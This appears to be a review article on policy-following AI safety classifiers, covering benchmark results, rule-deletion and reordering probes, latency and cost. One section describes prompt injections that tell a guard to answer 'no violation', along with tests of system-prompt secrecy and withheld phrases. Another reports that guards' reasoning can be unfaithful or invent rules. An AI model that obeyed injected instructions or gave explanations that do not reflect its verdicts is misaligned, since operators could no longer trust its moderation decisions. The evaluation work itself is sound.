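| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
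| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 17.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% |

Asking about one rule at a time more than doubles gpt-oss-safeguard's average and brings it close to that of GPT-5.5, a much more general model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guard has more trouble combining a policy's rules than applying them one at a time. The breakdown by level supports this, since splitting the policy gains more than 50 points where the rules interact but only 8.5 where they are separate.

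Part of that second gain comes from how the benchmark prepares the policy. In the one-rule format, the guard receives each rule together with the relevant parts of the policy, so it doesn't have to work out which exceptions apply to which rules. A developer who wanted the same benefit would have to do that work on their own policy and pay for many more calls. SafePyramid's policies average 16, 29 and 33 rules at the three levels, and the guard runs once per rule instead of once per conversation, rereading the conversation each time.

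On separate rules, DynaGuard-8B matched the full list exactly in 6.5% of cases and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in 46.5%. DynaGuard's result is harder to reconcile with its 73.1% on DynaBench. Part of the explanation is again that errors compound across rules. With 16 rules per policy and independent errors, the exact-match figures would correspond to about 84% and 95% accuracy per rule. Real errors probably cluster, but the calculation shows how a moderate difference per rule becomes a large one per policy. A developer with a 16-rule policy would still get an incorrect list from DynaGuard nearly every time.

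With separate rules, models often match a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. With exceptions, they often rely on one phrase that seems to trigger the exception and miss the context that rules it out. More reasoning helps with the harder policies. For GPT-5.5, the highest reasoning setting beat the lowest by 5.5 points on exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points on invented frameworks, but there was little difference on separate rules.

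Language models wrote SafePyramid and did most of the checking. Grok-4.1 produced the conversations, and three other models each wrote the policies for one level, so the drop in scores between levels could partly reflect the change of writer. For each policy, the three models that had not written it voted on the correct labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task itself. Exact match requires every label in a case to match, so if 1% of labels were wrong, even a perfect guard would fail about 28% of the cases with 33-rule policies. Errors at that rate could not explain GPT-5.5's exact match of 12.9% on invented frameworks.

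### Guards do best on their own makers' tests

Many tests of custom policies come from teams that are also presenting a guard. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, reports F1 scores of 91% and 75% for the guard of that name on two tests its developers built, compared with 77% and 67% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Feng and colleagues later ran YuFeng-XGuard on DynaBench and on their own test, AdaptiveSafety. AdaptiveSafety has 1,000 records of user requests and AI agents' actions, and its policies contain up to 100 rules.

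| Model (September 2026) | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 77.3% | 67.0% |
| AdaGuard-8B, from Feng and colleagues | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 30.3% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 79.7% |

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each lose at least ten points on the other team's test, while GPT-5.2, which comes from neither team, scores about the same on both. Half the AdaptiveSafety cases are violations, so DynaGuard's 67.0% is no better than flagging everything. YuFeng-XGuard's score drops the most, but Feng and colleagues had to fit each policy into a single custom category for it, and some of its outputs were unusable. A guard's score on its maker's test is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will apply another developer's policy.

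A model can also be too lenient on one test and too strict on another. On one of the YuFeng-XGuard tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a precision of 99% and a recall of 64%, so it missed more than a third of the violations. On the other, its precision was 52% and its recall 95%, so about half its flags were wrong. A general instruction to be stricter would have improved its results on the first test but worsened them on the second.

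A test can use unseen policies and still cover familiar harms. Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One, whose AdaGuard is unrelated to the other guard of that name, reserved 20 categories from public safety datasets for testing and wrote new policies for them. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 for violations and the F1 for acceptable content. In October 2026 they reported 86.7% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low reasoning effort, 79.4% for DynaGuard-8B with reasoning, 73.7% for Llama Guard 3 and 71.2% for ShieldGemma. The policies were new to every guard, but the harms were the usual ones, which is probably why Llama Guard 3 did so much better than on DynaBench. Raising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort to high lowered its score to 77.7% and increased the average time per case from 8 to 63 seconds.

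Averages also hide large differences between policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 scores for NVIDIA's guard that range from 72% on policies for a game to 100% on policies for a language-learning service. Turning on reasoning raised the game score to 83% but lowered the score for a film scenario from 86% to 73%.

### A real platform's policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand. They gave models up to 177 rules from Bluesky's published policy and from the provider of its automated moderation. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the models had only an approximation of the full policy.

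In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 2.7% broke the policy. The best model, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 60%. It found about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Bluesky's own system scored 22% because it found only about three violations, though it flagged nothing wrongly. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the leading models all reached 92%, but 84% of those posts were violations, so flagging everything would have scored 91%. The 60% on random posts is more impressive, though it is a rough estimate because the sample had only 27 violations.

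The general-purpose models used the written rules. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to the category names, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts and their F1 rose by up to a quarter. Llama Guard, the only specialised safety model in the study, scored 14%, while the general model it was built from scored 44%. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full policy. Its training on a fixed list of harms seems to have made it worse at following a different policy. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts only text, while many of the posts contained images.

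## Do verdicts really follow the policy, and what else limits these guards?

A high benchmark score does not prove that a guard used the policy, so several teams have tested this by editing the policy while keeping the content fixed.

### Deleting the broken rule

In May 2026, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported two probes of this kind in *LPG*. In the deletion probe, the team took conversations that broke a policy and removed from the policy only the rules that each one broke. The remaining policy didn't prohibit the content, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half the size, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

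DynaGuard therefore kept flagging nearly two-thirds of the conversations after the relevant rules were removed. Its verdicts still depended partly on the policy. With every rule deleted, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. Perhaps the presence of any list of rules makes DynaGuard flag misbehaviour based on patterns learned in training, whatever the rules say. Some conversations may also have broken a remaining rule without being labelled for it.

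The team concludes that guard training eroded an ability that general-purpose models keep. The evidence for this is weaker because DynaGuard-8B started from Qwen3-8B, which was not in the probe. It is also unclear whether the percentages include cases that a model had called safe before the deletion. If they do, a model that rarely flags anything would score well, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy.

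The other probe changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. On 2,000 cases from the GuardSet-X test set, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.65% to an average of 74.23%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. Moving one rule to the top of a policy could therefore change verdicts unrelated to that rule.

### When the content gives the answer away

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models and Llama Guard 3 on cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not". The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases after deletion, 8.2% after replacement and 7.0% after reversal. However, an unchanged verdict does not always mean that the model ignored the rule.

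Yet the general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the correct rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by no more than four points. Evidently, they could tell whether the conduct in most cases was lawful without being given the rule. For each general-purpose model, Sadhu and colleagues also selected the cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which numbered 94 to 187 out of more than 3,000. The models followed the rule closely in those cases, although this selection guarantees part of that result.

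This experiment is also harder to interpret than the deletion probe in *LPG*, where other rules remained and "safe" was clearly the correct verdict. Here the only rule is deleted, so no verdict is correct, and a model that falls back on legal information from its training has not really made a mistake.

The researchers put each rule into a custom category for Llama Guard 3, which returned "compliant" almost every time. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

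### Enforcing a new rule

Deleting a rule tests whether a guard stops enforcing it. *SingGuard* also tests whether guards start enforcing a new rule, using 2,000 examples in four equal groups. Each example's policy may contain a new rule covering the content, along with other rules that do not apply.

| Accuracy (June 2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B, general-purpose | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normally safe, but a new rule prohibits it | 38.0% | 57.0% |
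| Normally unsafe, and only a new rule prohibits it | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Normally unsafe, but no current rule prohibits it | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Normally safe, and no current rule prohibits it | 94.4% | 91.6% |

The top row is the hardest because the guard has to flag something it was trained to treat as harmless. SingGuard's best mode still missed 43% of these cases, compared with the 50% that random guessing would miss.

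Across the two groups of violations, SingGuard caught 66%, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its false alarm rate was only slightly higher, at 18% versus 16%, so the gain does not come simply from flagging more of everything. But the medical forum would need a guard that lets content through when the usual rule is missing. SingGuard was no better than Qwen3-VL-8B at this, even though its training included examples whose label changed from unsafe to safe under an edited policy.

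### LPG: verdicts tied to rule numbers

The Johns Hopkins team built its own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), in response to the two probes. LPG's verdict must name the broken rules, as in "unsafe, policy 3", so training can penalise a correct "unsafe" that names the wrong rule. The team also gave nearly every training example a newly sampled and shuffled list of rules, which makes it hard for the model to rely on a rule's position.

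Naming the right rule usually takes some reasoning, and written reasoning is slow because a model normally writes one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next step. LPG does most of this reasoning without words. At each step, it passes the numbers that represent the model's internal state through a small network and uses the result as the next input. It takes four of these steps for the user's intent and six for the policy, then writes only the verdict.

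These ten "latent tokens" need their own training because nobody can write down what they should contain. The team trained LPG to match the internal state of a teacher that writes out its reasoning, at the point where the verdict begins. Removing this part of the training lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. LPG also had to reconstruct short summaries of the teacher's reasoning from its latent tokens, which was meant to keep the tokens connected to the policy.

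| Results from May 2026 | Accuracy on GuardSet-X | Accuracy on modified DynaBench | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.3 s |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.4 s |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.7 s |

LPG's speed gain is convincing. The team modified DynaBench by shuffling some policies and deleting the violated rule from others. On this benchmark, LPG scored within a point of a version that wrote out its reasoning, and LPG took about a fifth of the time. The accuracy gain on GuardSet-X is less impressive than it looks, because LPG trained on other examples from the same dataset. On the modified DynaBench, LPG was only 0.4 points ahead of DynaGuard-8B. The paper does not report how often LPG's verdict changed when the violated rule was deleted.

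That figure comes from an independent audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave LPG 200 violations, each with the broken rule and four unrelated ones, and it flagged 182. When they deleted the broken rule, the verdict changed to safe in 44.5% of those 182 cases. The result was the same when they deleted the unrelated rules too, so LPG still flagged more than half of the 182 cases with no policy at all.

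The audit's cases require a guard to use both the rule and the content. In one example, a bank may make simplified checks on a dormant personal account holding less than $1,000 or a dormant institutional account holding less than $5,000. The rule therefore allows these checks on an institutional account with $2,500 but not on a personal account with the same amount. A second rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts. A guard that uses only the rule or only the account cannot get all four combinations right.

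LPG got all four right in 1% of the 200 sets, while guessing would succeed in about 6%. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which allowed the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. Comparing amounts with limits is an unusual skill for a content filter, so this may not be a fair test of LPG. That explanation fits the deletion result less well, because deletion leaves no limit to compare. LPG handled reordering fairly well, giving the same verdict in 92.5% of cases.

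Written reasoning greatly improved results on these sets. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, never got all four cases in a set right when it had to answer in one token, but it did so in 74.4% of sets when it reasoned step by step. The second figure comes from only 40 sets, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample size.

The audit also gives a reason to be cautious about DynaBench scores. On that test, LPG separated violations from acceptable conversations better with no policy than with the correct one. This may be partly because its input window holds only 1,024 tokens, so a long policy can push out part of the conversation. But Sadhu and colleagues also found that a simple word-frequency classifier, trained on part of the test set without the policies, could separate the rest almost perfectly. It did little better than chance when trained on DynaBench's separate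 training data. The word patterns it relied on are therefore a flaw in the test set, and a guard such as DynaGuard would not necessarily have learned them.

### AdaGuard: training on matched pairs

Feng and colleagues tried to fix the problem through the training data for their guard model AdaGuard, released in September 2026. Some examples keep an AI agent's actions the same but change a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy. Others keep the policy the same but change what the agent did, for instance from carrying out a request to refusing it. A model that ignores either the policy or the behaviour will get some of these examples wrong.

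Such pairs can teach fine distinctions. For example, an agent that tries and fails to delete a file has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them. The training examples also vary the order and labels of the rules so that AdaGuard learns to ignore such changes.

AdaGuard-8B named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases on its makers' test and 70.7% on DynaBench. On its makers' test, the overall verdict was right in 88.4% of cases even when the policy had 51 to 100 rules. These results suggest that AdaGuard uses the policy more than most guards do, but Feng and colleagues do not report a deletion probe. They also did not train a version without the matched pairs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from those pairs.

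### Hostile text in the content

The content a guard checks may include a prompt injection, such as an instruction telling the guard to answer "no violation". Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that Llama Guard might be vulnerable to prompt injection because it is a language model. Researchers have since published successful attacks on several guard models.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes tests with conflicting instructions, but OpenAI ran them with the model acting as a chatbot. In the phrase tests, for example, a system or developer message prohibits a phrase such as "access granted", and the user tries to trick the model into writing it.

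| Share of tests passed (October 2025) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Resists prompt injection | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholds a phrase, system against user | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Withholds a phrase, developer against user | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
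| Protects a password, system against user | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Protects a password, developer against user | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

The smaller guard did worse than its base model on all six tests, and the larger one did worse on four. OpenAI does not know why.

These scores do not measure how often an attacker could get a wrong verdict from gpt-oss-safeguard. Writing a prohibited phrase in a chat is a different failure from labelling a threat as acceptable, and the guard may be less likely to obey instructions in content it is classifying under a policy. OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would add hostile instructions to known violations and measure how many more the guard misses.

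The scores are still a reason for concern because the content to classify usually arrives as a user message, and a guard that follows user messages too readily could follow instructions in that content. OpenAI considers resistance to such instructions less important for these models because it recommends them only for internal use, but an internal guard still processes text written by outsiders.

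Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard with the policy in the system instruction and the agent's record in a marked, untrusted section. The guard is meant to treat any instruction inside that section as evidence about what happened. This is a sensible precaution, but they do not report how well it withstands an attack.

### Explanations can be wrong

Written reasoning and rule numbers help a developer check a verdict, but neither shows what caused it. In the audit, LPG named the right rule 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdict rarely changed when the researchers replaced that rule with one that allowed the conduct. A moderator who saw "unsafe, policy 3" could reasonably but mistakenly assume that the wording of rule 3 had decided the case.

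Written reasoning can also come after the model has already given a verdict. SingGuard's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe" even in its slow mode, and its developers noticed that the reasoning could just justify that opening word. They therefore excluded the word from the reinforcement learning update and rewarded the final answer, which encourages the model to correct a wrong first guess.

The reasoning may also be untrue. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard can invent rules. Feng and colleagues did not check whether AdaGuard's explanations were factually correct. *ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes a way to measure such problems. It scores whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and takes a weighted average of the two. The score can filter out bad training examples, but a high score only shows that the policy, reasoning and verdict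 are consistent, and the model could still have reached its verdict in some other way.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

A classifier trained on enough good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI suggests that building one may be worth the effort for complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison. The classifier's advantage probably comes from its labels, which record thousands of decisions about borderline cases, more than a policy of a few hundred words could include.

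Reasoning also takes time. In tests by Rad and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 8 seconds at low effort, compared with 0.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 2.3 for DynaGuard-8B without reasoning. At medium effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 22.1 seconds, and its F1 on unseen policies did not improve.

Some guards save time by reasoning only about hard cases. SingGuard's hybrid mode calculates its confidence in the opening verdict from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", much as ShieldGemma does with "Yes" and "No". It reasons further only if that confidence isn't above a set threshold. In the policy-shift test, this mode averaged 73.8% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the slow mode and 72.0% for the fast one. It took 0.67 seconds per case, compared with 7.28 for the slow mode. The saving depends on the confidence being reliable, and a guard can give a wrong verdict with high confidence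 when a rule is unlike any in its training.

The other AdaGuard, from Rad and colleagues, instead learns to decide which policies to reason about. During training, the team compared the model's verdicts on the same case with and without reasoning. The model earned the most reward when reasoning corrected a mistake and lost the most when reasoning introduced one. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and introduced mistakes in about 17%. This helps explain why more reasoning does not always raise a guard's score.

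OpenAI saves time and computing by running its slower model on only some content. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out possibly relevant content, and only that content goes to Safety Reasoner, the internal counterpart of gpt-oss-safeguard. Rad and colleagues measured 0.83 seconds per message for Llama Guard 3 and 8.12 seconds for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. If a filter as fast as Llama Guard 3 passed 10% of messages to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the average would be about 1.6 seconds (0.83 + 0.1 × 8.12).

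The filter has to catch nearly every violation, because the slower guard never receives what the filter misses. If the filter catches 95% of violations and the guard catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. A filter can also cancel out the benefit of an editable policy. If the children's learning app adds a rule about refunds, a filter trained to find self-harm will not pass refund messages to the guard, so the new rule will have little effect until the developer changes the filter too.

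In some cases OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner alongside the main model so that users don't have to wait for its verdict. The system can intervene if the review finds a problem, but by then the user may have received part of the reply. For images and for Sora 2, its video generator, OpenAI checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.
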